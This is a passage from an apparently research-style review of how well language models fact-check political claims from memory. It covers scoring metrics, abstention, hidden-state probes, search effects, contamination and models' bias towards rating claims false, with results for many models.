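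A language model may have picked up similar associations in training. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) tested this with posts on X by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. A language model played different voters and reacted to each post under different leaders' names. The name changed its reaction to identical text, and the name of Santiago Abascal, leader of the right-wing party Vox, worsened the reaction most. Differences between the posts had a larger effect, however, and Abascal's posts were the worst received even without a name. The study measured how simulated voters received the posts, not whether the model classified them as true, so it shows only that such an effect is possible in a memory test.

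Researchers could check whether the speaker's name affects the model's answer by asking about each claim with the real name, with no name and with another politician's name. This works when the claim is equally true whoever says it, as with a claim about the national unemployment rate. But changing the name attached to "I voted against the bank bailouts" changes the claim itself. For statements like that, it may be better to write the speaker's name into the claim and leave out other details about the speaker.

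### Accuracy, macro-F1 and always answering "false"

Accuracy is the simplest score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{\text{number of claims}}$$

Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. On LIAR-New, a program that always answers "false" is 85.0% accurate if Half True is counted as true, while GPT-4 is 81.2% accurate.

Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring each label separately. For a label $k$, let $TP_k$ be the number of claims that the model correctly gives that label, $FP_k$ the number it wrongly gives the label, and $FN_k$ the number with that label that it misses. With $K$ labels,

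$$F1_k = \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F1_k$$

The results for the program that always answers "false" are:

| Label | Correct (TP) | Wrongly given (FP) | Missed (FN) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1,663 | 294 | 0 | 0.919 |
| True | 0 | 0 | 294 | 0 |
| Average (macro-F1) | | | | 0.459 |

GPT-4's macro-F1 of 0.688 is well above this, although its accuracy is lower. Some researchers use a weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to its frequency. This brings back much of the original problem, since the program would score 0.78.

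The lowest score worth taking seriously also depends on the number of labels. In DeVerna and colleagues' smaller sample, which has six ratings, a program that always chose False would have a macro-F1 of only 0.08. A score of 0.30 is clearly better than that, but it would be very poor on a test with two labels.

### What an abstention costs

GPT-4 sometimes answered 0.5 when Pelrine and colleagues had asked for 0 or 1, so they wrote a third prompt inviting it to answer 0.5 when it was uncertain or the statement lacked context. They also told it, "Do not make assumptions."

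They reported that this raised macro-F1 on LIAR-New by 8 percentage points, from 0.688 to 0.768, and accuracy on LIAR by 14 points compared with the tuned score prompt. Both gains apply only to the statements that GPT-4 judged. It abstained on 906 statements in LIAR-New, almost half, and on 914 of LIAR's 1,267, or 72%.

The figures change completely if abstentions count for something. The last two rows of this table are calculations from the published totals:

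| Treatment of abstentions | Accuracy on LIAR | Accuracy on LIAR-New |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 has to answer 0 or 1 | 66.5% | 81.2% |
| Abstentions left out | 82.2% | 92.3% |
| Abstentions replaced by a coin toss | 59% | 72% |
| Abstentions counted as errors | 23% | 49% |

Leaving abstentions out of the score rewards a model for answering only the easiest questions. Counting them as errors penalizes "I don't know" as much as a confident mistake, so a model does best by always guessing.

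Another option is to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a correct answer on LIAR earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero. GPT-4 gets about 419 points when it has to answer and 227 when it can abstain. If a wrong answer loses two points instead, the totals are about −5 and 164, so GPT-4 scores higher when it can abstain. The right penalty depends on the purpose. A newsroom that publishes the answers might choose the harsher one, but a researcher looking for traces of knowledge might not.

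These totals imply that when GPT-4 had to choose, it was right on about 60% of the 914 statements it declined to judge under the other prompt, assuming its answers to the rest were the same under both prompts. Always answering "true" gets 56% on LIAR as a whole, so there was some reason for GPT-4 to abstain.

DeVerna and colleagues left the "Not Enough Information" label out of their macro-F1 average because no claim has it as the correct answer. By their description, they kept the claims that the model gave this label. An abstention on a False claim would then count as a missed False, but not as a wrong use of another rating. A wrong answer counts as both, so abstaining would lower the score, but by less than a wrong answer.

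A model may also abstain for different reasons. On LIAR-New, GPT-4 appropriately answered 0.5 for 306 of the 449 statements that people had judged impossible to evaluate. But it also answered 0.5 for 248 statements that had enough context, perhaps because it lacked the facts. A test could offer "I don't know" and "the statement is unclear" as separate answers, since only "I don't know" is evidence about the model's memory. A report should also give the share of claims the model answered along with its accuracy on them.

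### Squared error and cautious answers

Rothermel and colleagues build abstention into the VeriTaS scale from −1 to 1, where a model that can't tell answers 0. They use the mean squared error, as the FACT5 researchers did. If $s_i$ is the correct score for claim $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ is the model's answer and $N$ is the number of claims,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2$$

If a claim's score is 1 and the model answers −1, the difference is 2 and its square is 4. One reversed verdict among 100 answers adds 0.04 to the average. Being wrong by a third of a point on 36 of the 100 claims has the same effect. A model that always answers 0 gets an average of about 1.00, the same as one that reverses a quarter of its verdicts and gets the rest exactly right.

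As with FACT5, this measure rewards caution. Suppose a model is 70% sure that a claim is true, its confidence is justified, and the correct score is either 1 or −1:

| Answer | Squared error if the claim is true | Squared error if it is false | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

If a model thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true, its best answer under squared error is 0.4, or in general $2p-1$ for a probability $p$ that the claim is true. A firm "true" does worse than abstaining unless the model is more than 75% sure. This is useful if researchers want models to report their real confidence, but a low squared error can come from careful hedging as well as from knowledge.

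Mean absolute error, which doesn't square the differences, by contrast favors firm answers. At 70% confidence that a claim is true, the expected error is 0.60 for a firm "true", 0.84 for an answer of 0.4 and 1.00 for an answer of 0.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. On the latest VeriTaS claims, without search, Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower squared error than Gemini 3 Flash (0.453 versus 0.632). But Gemini put 81.4% of the claims in the right one of three categories (compromised, uncertain or intact), compared with 62.2% for Claude, and it also had a lower absolute error. Claude probably gave more cautious answers.

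### Asking how sure the model is

When a test uses a model's stated confidence, it helps to know whether that confidence tracks accuracy. Rivera and colleagues had GPT-4 score LIAR's statements and then asked it, in a second prompt, how certain it was of each answer. Most of its certainty ratings were between 70 and 90. It was right 68.6% of the time when it reported more than 50% certainty and 52.1% of the time when it reported less.

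They also inferred confidence from repeated answers. They asked for ten truthfulness scores per statement and averaged their distance from 50, so scores near 0 or 100 counted as confident. They then tested whether the confidence figures were calibrated, so that, for example, answers with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13.9 percentage points for the repeated answers and 26.0 for GPT-4's stated certainty. Combining the two, with more weight on the repeated answers, reduced the gap to 7.6.

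The improvement is less impressive on the Brier score, which squares the gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) for each answer and averages the results. No method scored below 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a program would get by always reporting 50% confidence. So the confidence figures could be about right on average and still be of little help in deciding which individual answers to trust.

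### Reading the model's internal states

Some researchers give the model a claim to process and train a small program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal calculations whether the claim is true, rather than asking the model for a verdict. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tests a recent example, INTRA, on three fairly small open models.

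A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. INTRA turns these into one score for the claim:

1. It combines the tokens. Let $h_{l,i}$ be the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. A learned list of numbers, $\theta$, determines how much weight each token gets, and the weights add up to 1:

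$$h_l = \sum_i \alpha_{l,i}\,h_{l,i}, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top h_{l,i})}{\sum_j \exp(\theta^\top h_{l,j})}$$

2. It makes a prediction at each layer. Learned weights $W$ turn the combined state into a number, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes that number into a probability between 0 and 1 that the claim is true:

$$p_l = \sigma(W^\top h_l)$$

3. It combines the layers. A function $q$ puts the probabilities from different layers on a comparable scale, and a regression gives each layer a weight $\beta_l$ and adds a constant $b$:

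$$\text{INTRA} = \sum_l \beta_l\,q(p_l) + b$$

INTRA uses only the middle third of the layers, 11 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B. On claims from AVeriTeC, this worked much better than layer 16 alone.

The training examples are simple claims such as "Kwak Hee-ju plays table tennis". Llama produced them by answering questions from the PopQA collection, and the researchers labeled each answer as correct or incorrect. They fit $\theta$ and $W$ on one part of this data and the layer weights on another. None of the training data comes from political fact-checks.

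Vazhentsev and colleagues then tested INTRA on nine datasets, two of which contain fact-checked claims. After they removed claims that were unclear on their own, 349 remained from AVeriTeC and 1,131 from X-Fact, which covers 25 languages. The table gives the area under the ROC curve as a percentage. This is the chance that a method ranks a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, so guessing scores 50.

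| Method | AVeriTeC: Llama 3.1 8B | AVeriTeC: Ministral 8B | AVeriTeC: Phi-4 mini | X-Fact: Llama 3.1 8B | X-Fact: Ministral 8B | X-Fact: Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTRA | 66.7 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| Asking for a verdict | 62.9 | 63.0 | 53.0 | 51.9 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Probability of the sentence | 67.4 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 53.5 | 47.8 | 45.8 |
| Asking, with search results | 74.4 | 77.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |

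Among the methods without search that the researchers tried on all three models, INTRA had the highest average across the nine datasets, at 73.3, compared with 72.0 for asking the model. But the average includes much easier claims, such as which country a city is in, where INTRA scored 99.0 with Llama. On AVeriTeC, INTRA did no better than using the probability that the model assigns to the sentence, which requires no training. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 76.7 on AVeriTeC and 62.8 on X-Fact without search.

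On X-Fact, asking for a verdict also had the disadvantage that the small models refused to answer, or did something similar, for up to 58% of non-English claims. A probe gives a result even when the model would refuse to answer, so it is useful for separating the information a model contains from whether it will answer. Probing is also faster than asking. But it requires access to the model's internal states, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide for their leading models.

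### Knowledge or learned cues

A probe learns from examples, so its success depends on those examples as well as on the model. INTRA wasn't trained on PolitiFact's ratings, so it can't have learned from them which topics or phrases tend to get a low rating. The PopQA test also shares no people or question templates with the PopQA training set. INTRA still works on claims about cities and companies, which suggests that it picks up something fairly general.

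Because the training examples were Llama's own right and wrong answers, the probe may have learned to recognise combinations of words that are unfamiliar to the model, rather than truth. True claims are often familiar, but so is a false rumour that thousands of websites have repeated. The good result for sentence probability on AVeriTeC makes this explanation more plausible. Vazhentsev and colleagues also suspect that the simple template datasets have become too easy through repeated use, and that researchers have designed methods to suit them. One older probe scored 99.9 with Llama on the city claims its inventors had designed it for, but 63.0 on AVeriTeC.

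A researcher could look for cues by running the probe on claims about things the model can't know, such as unpredictable events after its knowledge cutoff, or on LIAR-New's statements with missing context. If the probe still separated true from false, something other than knowledge would have to explain the result, as with RoBERTa's success on the statements that nobody could evaluate.

A probe that passed this test could still find facts that the model fails to use. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models sometimes hold a correct answer internally while giving a wrong one. If in-memory knowledge means facts that a model can use, the probe's success alone isn't enough to show it. Comparing the probe's score with the model's own answers would show which facts the model seems to hold but doesn't produce when asked.

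## What models have scored from memory, with search and with the fact-check supplied

In May 2023, PolitiFact tested ChatGPT, then six months old, on 40 of its own fact-checks. Abels (2023) reported in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?* that ChatGPT gave the same rating as the journalists half the time. Its answers were inconsistent, and its knowledge was out of date.

Emma Hoes, Sacha Altay and Juan Bermeo ran a much larger test that year in *Leveraging ChatGPT for Efficient Fact-Checking*. ChatGPT judged 12,784 statements true or false with 72% accuracy, according to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025). It did far worse on PolitiFact's full scale, where DeVerna and colleagues report accuracy ranging from 10% on True statements to 47% on Mostly True ones. Quelle and Bovet then added a Google search in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*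 (2023). The search improved accuracy on true-or-false judgments, but accuracy on the six ratings still ranged from 0% to 86%.

### Fifteen models on the same PolitiFact claims

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on their smaller sample of 6,137 claims. The prompt defined the six ratings, allowed models to abstain and asked for a short justification. The table gives macro-F1, and the two GPT search models share a row with the ordinary versions.

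| Model | From memory | With search | With six summaries, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.15 | – | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.25 | – | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.25 | – | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.27 | – | 0.90 |
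| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |

All the scores from memory are above the 0.08 that a program would get by always answering False. But GPT-4o's accuracy was lower than that program's, with the right rating for 27% of the claims instead of 31%. o1 chose the right rating for 42%. Some of GPT-4o's misses may be abstentions, which count as wrong here, but DeVerna and colleagues published abstention rates only for the tests with summaries.

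The smallest Llama model correctly labelled 78% of the Mostly False claims, but only 17% of its Mostly False answers were right, so it must have given that answer to about 70% of all claims. It almost never answered True or Half True. Its score of 0.14 therefore hardly measures its political knowledge.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did little better. Stanford's summary of the study, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, gives the average gain as 0.06, but in the paper that figure covers only the models that improved. The average falls to about 0.04 when it includes Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 0.03 lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the gain came from o1, which beat GPT-4o by 0.12. The small average gain makes sense if the models mainly lacked facts, because thinking for longer can't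 supply an employment figure that a model never learned.

DeVerna and colleagues also split the scores by the year of the fact-check, from 2007 to 2024, and found them largely stable. Two opposing trends could be cancelling out. Older claims might be easier because the web has had longer to repeat the facts behind them. But PolitiFact checked more viral posts and gave more False ratings in later years, and such posts may be easier to reject.

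### The same memory with two, three or five labels

A macro-F1 of 0.26 is hard to compare with the 72% that ChatGPT got in 2023 because the two tests had different numbers of labels. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) varied the number of labels while keeping the claims and models the same. They used 17,856 PolitiFact claims, leaving out social media posts, and gave four Llama 3 models the speaker and the occasion with each claim. They merged Pants on Fire into False, and in the two-label version they counted Half True as true.

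They also trained ModernBERT, a language model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as the largest Llama, to predict the labels from the claim, occasion and speaker. The table compares accuracy:

| Labels | Llama 3.3 70B, from memory | Trained ModernBERT | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 35.7% | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Three | 55.6% | 53.0% | 47.3% |
| Two | 70.7% | 65.2% | 52.7% |

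Llama did better than always guessing the most common label by 18 percentage points when there were two labels, but by only six when there were five. So a good part of the poor results on the full scale comes from difficulty telling neighbouring ratings apart.

It is more worrying that ModernBERT did about as well as Llama with five labels. A model that small can't hold much about state budgets or voting records, so it probably relied on patterns in PolitiFact's ratings, as RoBERTa seems to have done on LIAR-New. Llama had seen only one worked example and may have reached its answers quite differently, but a score of 35% on five labels is not enough to show that a model knows the facts, since a program can get that score with very few of them.

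### How much of the benefit of search is finding the verdict

Search raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 by 0.50, far more than the gap between any two models' scores from memory. It lowered the scores of both Gemini models, probably because they hardly used it. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a web address in 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking gave none.

GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. For those claims, the test largely measured whether it could find PolitiFact's verdict. Even if it got all of them right, reaching its overall accuracy of 77% would require it to be right on about 57% of the others, which is twice its accuracy from memory. For those other claims, it may have read PolitiFact's article without linking to it, or found the same claim on Snopes or FactCheck.org, which were also among its most cited sources.

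The test by Sahitaj and colleagues helps here because they tried to keep fact-checks out. They searched the web for each claim and gave the models short extracts from the top ten results. They excluded well-known American fact-checking sites and any extract containing words like "PolitiFact" or "debunk". With five labels, macro-F1 rose by only 0.02 to 0.04:

| Model | From memory | With filtered search results |
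|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.216 | 0.259 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.244 | 0.278 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.314 | 0.335 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.314 | 0.351 |

The contrast with GPT-4o comes partly from how the models searched. The Llama models couldn't choose their own search terms or open a page, and an extract of a sentence or two often leaves out the relevant figure. But the difference is so large that much of GPT-4o's gain probably came from finding existing fact-checks. Search would help less with a politician's new claim, which nobody has fact-checked yet.

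### Copying a verdict and weighing evidence

The program that chose the six summaries for DeVerna and colleagues included the right one for 98% of the claims. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so scores of about 0.9 mostly reflect finding and copying an answer.

Llama 3.2 3B got only 41% of the ratings right even when given six fact-check summaries. GPT-4o mini scored lower with both summaries and search (0.81) than with summaries alone (0.89), perhaps because the search results distracted it. GPT-4o with both had the highest score in the study, 0.92, but it correctly rated only 64% of the Pants on Fire claims, compared with at least 93% for every other rating. The program found the right summary less often for those claims, and GPT-4o probably rated many of them False.

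DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because the summaries included the verdict along with the information. Testing the reasoning would require supplying the facts without the verdict.

In *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) took about 3,000 PolitiFact articles, spread evenly over five labels, and paid three people to delete everything that revealed the verdict or came from the journalist's own analysis. In an article about a photo that supposedly showed a car crash in Eminence, Indiana, for example, they cut the remark that someone was "mischaracterizing" an old picture, along with similar hints. Each article took 20 to 25 minutes. They removed 25% of the text from articles on False claims but only 10% from those on True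 ones, evidently because the journalists had written more commentary when refuting a claim. The resulting dataset, Politi-Fact-Only, contains 2,982 claims.

Three small models rated the claims with the original and the cleaned articles. These are their macro-F1 scores:

| Model | Original article | Cleaned article |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.20 |

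Shukla and colleagues describe this as an average drop of 22% in macro-F1, but their figures show that macro-F1 fell by 0.26 on average, more than half its original value. The 22 matches the percentage-point fall in micro-F1, which here is the same as accuracy.

Random guessing on five equally common labels would score about 0.20, so Llama and Gemma barely beat chance even with most of a fact-checking article to read. Gemma scored highest with the original articles and lowest with the cleaned ones, which suggests that it was particularly good at picking up the journalists' hints. The cleaning also removed the reasoning that connected the facts, which made the task itself harder. These are small models, and a leading model's score might fall much less.

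In the same study, one version of a system that breaks claims into questions had Llama 3.1 70B answer the questions from memory, without seeing the article. It scored 0.26 on the cleaned dataset and 0.22 on the original. Because this version didn't use the articles, the two scores should have been nearly equal, so the gap gives a rough idea of how much results like these can differ for incidental reasons.

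In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), Glockner, Hou and Gurevych warned about leaked verdicts. They argued that the evidence in a dataset should be sufficient to refute the claim and should not come from an existing fact-check. None of the datasets they surveyed met both conditions, and models trained on one large dataset relied on the leaked evidence. The conditions are hard to meet together because often nobody has gathered enough evidence to refute a rumour until a fact-checker does.

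Supplying good evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer either. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, first tested five open models from memory on three older collections of claims. Two of the collections, HOVER and FEVEROUS, draw on Wikipedia, and the third, ClimateFEVER, is about the climate. The models had to say whether each claim was supported or refuted:

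| Collection | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with the relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 53–64% | 61–65% |
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% |
| ClimateFEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% |

The high scores on ClimateFEVER are less impressive than they look because roughly 70% of its claims have the same label. The researchers then placed the evidence within unrelated text from an encyclopedia article about llamas. Accuracy was usually lowest when the evidence was somewhere in the middle. In one of the worst cases, Qwen2.5 7B scored 33% on ClimateFEVER with the evidence four fifths of the way through a long prompt, compared with 75% when given only the claim. A poor score with evidence would therefore not show that this model remembers little.

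### VeriTaS claims from the first quarter of 2026

Rothermel and colleagues tested more recent models on 1,000 VeriTaS claims from January to March 2026, half of them true. All the claims are newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs. In the test with search, a model could search up to five times. The program removed pages published after the claim, which should keep out the fact-check.

At least a fifth of the claims have no picture or video, and these come closest to testing what models remember about politics. Rothermel and colleagues report only squared error for these claims. Lower is better, and always answering 0 gives about 1. The table shows accuracy for all 1,000 claims, in three categories.

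| Model | Squared error, text-only claims, from memory | Same, with search | Accuracy, all claims, from memory | Same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.361 | 0.196 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.560 | 0.547 | 45.3% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.571 | 0.313 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.583 | 0.535 | 44.2% | 50.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.587 | 0.254 | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.625 | 0.158 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
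| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.659 | 0.277 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.703 | 0.236 | 77.2% | 87.2% |

The three models with the highest accuracy from memory have the worst squared error on the text-only claims, mainly because they give definite answers even when they are wrong.

Caution also helps explain why Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower mean squared error than Gemini 3 Flash across all 1,000 claims (0.453 against 0.632), even though it put more of them in the wrong category (38% against 19%). A complete reversal has a squared error of 4, so Claude can have reversed at most about 11% of the claims. Most of its wrong answers must have been off by less, and many were probably near the middle of the scale. Complete reversals could account for most of Gemini's wrong answers.

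Caution alone doesn't explain Claude's lead, however. Gemini had 81% of its answers on the right side. If it had made them all less extreme by the same amount, its squared error could have fallen only to about 0.61, hardly better than its actual score. To reach 0.453, Claude must have been firmer where it was right than where it was wrong, or leaned the right way more often than Gemini. Accuracy doesn't show this, because answers that lean only slightly the right way don't count as correct. GPT-5.2 also avoided firm answers, but its squared error was 0.701, so its caution was less well placed.

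With search, Claude's accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, to just below Gemini's, and its squared error on all the claims fell to 0.183, the lowest of any system. It seems to have given more definite answers once it had evidence. No system's error fell to 0.1, the level that Rothermel and colleagues consider acceptable.

Two systems built for fact-checking, DEFAME and Loki, did worse than the model they both used, Claude Opus 4.6, did on its own. DEFAME had a squared error of 0.282. Loki had 1.638, which is much worse than always answering 0.

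### Thirty languages and many refusals

Saju and colleagues asked five older models about 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict", and half-true claims counted as false. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 73%, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, and the accuracy figure leaves those out. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two:

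| Model | No verdict | Accuracy when it gave a verdict | Correct verdicts as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 41% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 34% |

GPT-3.5 gave many more correct verdicts than its more capable successor, GPT-4o, but mostly because GPT-4o declined more claims, so the difference doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 had more knowledge of the claims. If a coin toss had decided every claim a model declined, GPT-4o would have been right on about 63% of all claims and GPT-3.5 on about 66%. That gap is small, and GPT-4o could probably have done better than a coin toss on the claims it declined.

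GPT-3.5's error rate varied from 12.5% in Dutch to 49.9% in Serbian. A shortage of Serbian text in its training data may be one reason. But fact-checkers in different countries also choose different claims, and a model that tends to rate claims false could make more errors in languages where more of the published ratings are true or half-true.

All five models did better on claims worded as opinions than on those worded as plain facts. GPT-4o scored 79% on the first kind and 65% on the second. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on tone and plausibility than on knowledge. For example, claims in loaded language may be false more often, in which case a model could score well by distrusting them.

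### The bias towards answering "false"

Rothermel and colleagues found that many models lean strongly towards calling claims compromised. These are the squared errors from memory and with search, separately for true and false claims:

| Model | True claims, from memory | False claims, from memory | True claims, with search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.572 | 0.337 | 0.161 | 0.202 |
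| Gemma 4 31B | 1.059 | 0.290 | 0.277 | 0.438 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.097 | 0.167 | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.179 | 0.240 | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.210 | 0.049 | 0.643 | 0.132 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.270 | 0.635 | 1.032 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1.404 | 0.373 | 0.393 | 0.240 |
| GPT-4o | 1.418 | 0.247 | 1.362 | 0.333 |

When working from memory, every model except Claude would have done better on the true claims by answering 0 each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect on the false claims, but partly because it tended to rate claims false. Loki with Claude is the extreme case, with an error of 0.080 on false claims and 3.195 on true ones, so it must have rated nearly every claim false.

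The most likely explanation is that the claims were new. If an event is missing from a model's training data, the model can mistake a true report of it for a false one. If so, search should help mostly with the true claims, and for most of the models it did. With search, Gemini 3 Flash's error on true claims fell by about two thirds, while its error on false ones hardly changed. Gemma got worse on the false claims, perhaps because it found pages that repeated them.

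When Rothermel and colleagues compared original true claims with corrected ones, they also included 300 false claims. Gemini 3 Pro put 88.4% of the original true claims in the right category but only 74.7% of the false ones, so it leaned towards "true" in this test. The original true claims came from the whole collection, which goes back to 2020, so the model could have learned about many of the events. GPT-5.2 still did better on the false claims, classifying 82.0% of them correctly, compared with 71.4% of the original true ones.

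Novelty can't fully explain the bias towards judging claims false, because it also appears with old claims. On FEVEROUS, whose claims come from Wikipedia, Bernardelle and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B recognised 91% of the refuted claims from memory but only 34% of the supported ones. These claims often combine several details, and a model may reject the whole claim if one detail is unfamiliar. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was more balanced, recognising 67% of the refuted claims and 55% of the supported ones. Qwen2.5 7B had the opposite bias on HOVER, as did ChatGPT in the 2023 study by Hoes and colleagues, at least when there were only two labels.

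The bias can raise or lower a model's accuracy depending on the mix of labels. Llama 3.1 70B scored 62% on FEVEROUS, with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. If it correctly labelled the same shares of true and false claims in a collection like LIAR-New, where 85% of the labels are false, its accuracy would rise to about 82% with no gain in knowledge.

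## Knowing the fact or remembering the verdict

Suppose a researcher asks a model about Nikki Haley's claim that Obama and his labor board sued Boeing, and the model answers "Half True", as PolitiFact did. The model may know that the board's general counsel opened a case in 2011 and that nobody filed a lawsuit. It may remember little beyond PolitiFact's rating. Or it may know nothing about the case and guess that a governor's attack on the other party's president is probably a bit exaggerated.

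A memory test should give credit only for knowing the facts, wherever the model learned them. A model that learned the history of the Boeing case from PolitiFact's article, and can use it to answer other questions about the case, knows that history as well as a model that learned it from a newspaper. But remembering just the rating helps only with this one test item. Quelle and Bovet warned in 2023 that remembered fact-checks might be enough for judging old claims but not new ones.

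Researchers usually call this problem contamination. In the narrow sense, the term means that the training data included the test items or their answers. Some researchers also count the evidence that settles the items, and a few count any knowledge that covers the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of AI systems that search the web, points out that the usual checks for copied text can't detect such broad knowledge. It treats the knowledge as a source of bias, which makes sense in a test of searching, but a memory test is meant to measure that knowledge.

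### How far guessing goes

A claim's wording alone can raise accuracy by a few percentage points. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, trained several programs on PolitiFact claims without giving them the speaker or any evidence. The simplest one only counted words, so it can't have known any political facts, yet it chose the right rating out of six for 25.4% of the claims, compared with 19.8% for always choosing the most common rating. BERT, an early language model, reached 27.5%.

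These programs had learned from thousands of PolitiFact's own ratings, but a language model without that training can also guess fairly well. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, asked GPT-4o mini to rate how believable 280 claims were, all about events after its training data ended. The model rated a random true claim above a random false one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the researchers told it about common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear, the figure rose to about 82%.

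Some of this success may come from style, because GPT-4o wrote the false claims and the researchers took the true ones from news outlets and official sources. General knowledge also helped. On a seven-point scale, the model rated the true claims only 0.28 points higher than false claims for which it reported no factual basis, but 1.27 points higher than false claims whose subject it knew something about. A model can therefore do better than chance on new events partly by knowing how the world usually works, even if it doesn't know about the events themselves.

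The names in a claim offer further hints. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that three recent models recognised 93% to 99% of the public figures they were asked about and usually identified their occupations correctly, so a speaker's reputation could easily affect the models' answers. Familiar wording can also affect answers. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification* (2023), the older model FLAN-T5 was more likely to accept statements whose wording was more predictable to it.

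### Errors before and after the knowledge cutoff

One way to look for memory is to compare a model's errors on claims from before and after its knowledge cutoff. Rothermel and colleagues did this without letting the models search, using 2,500 VeriTaS claims, 100 from each quarter between 2020 and early 2026. The average squared error rose from roughly 0.6 before the cutoff to above 0.8 after it, close to the 1.0 or so that a model would get by always answering 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose especially sharply, from around 0.3 to over 0.7. Error also rose on claims with text alone, so the rise isn't explained by videos, which are harder to judge and have become more common.

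Rothermel and colleagues conclude that models have partly stored both claims and verdicts from before their cutoffs. The comparison is good evidence that the models had stored something useful, but it can't show that this included verdicts. Suppose Congress votes on a bill in March, a politician misdescribes the vote in April, and PolitiFact rates the statement a few days later. A model whose training data ends in February has seen neither the vote nor the rating. Its error would rise whether earlier models had relied on reports of the vote or on PolitiFact's verdict.

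The corrected claims in VeriTaS could help a little, because no fact-checker published a verdict on them in that form. If errors rose after the cutoff as much on corrected claims as on the originals, recall of verdicts alone would be a less likely explanation for the rise. But a fact-check usually gives the correct facts as well as the rating, so a model that remembered the article could still get both versions right.

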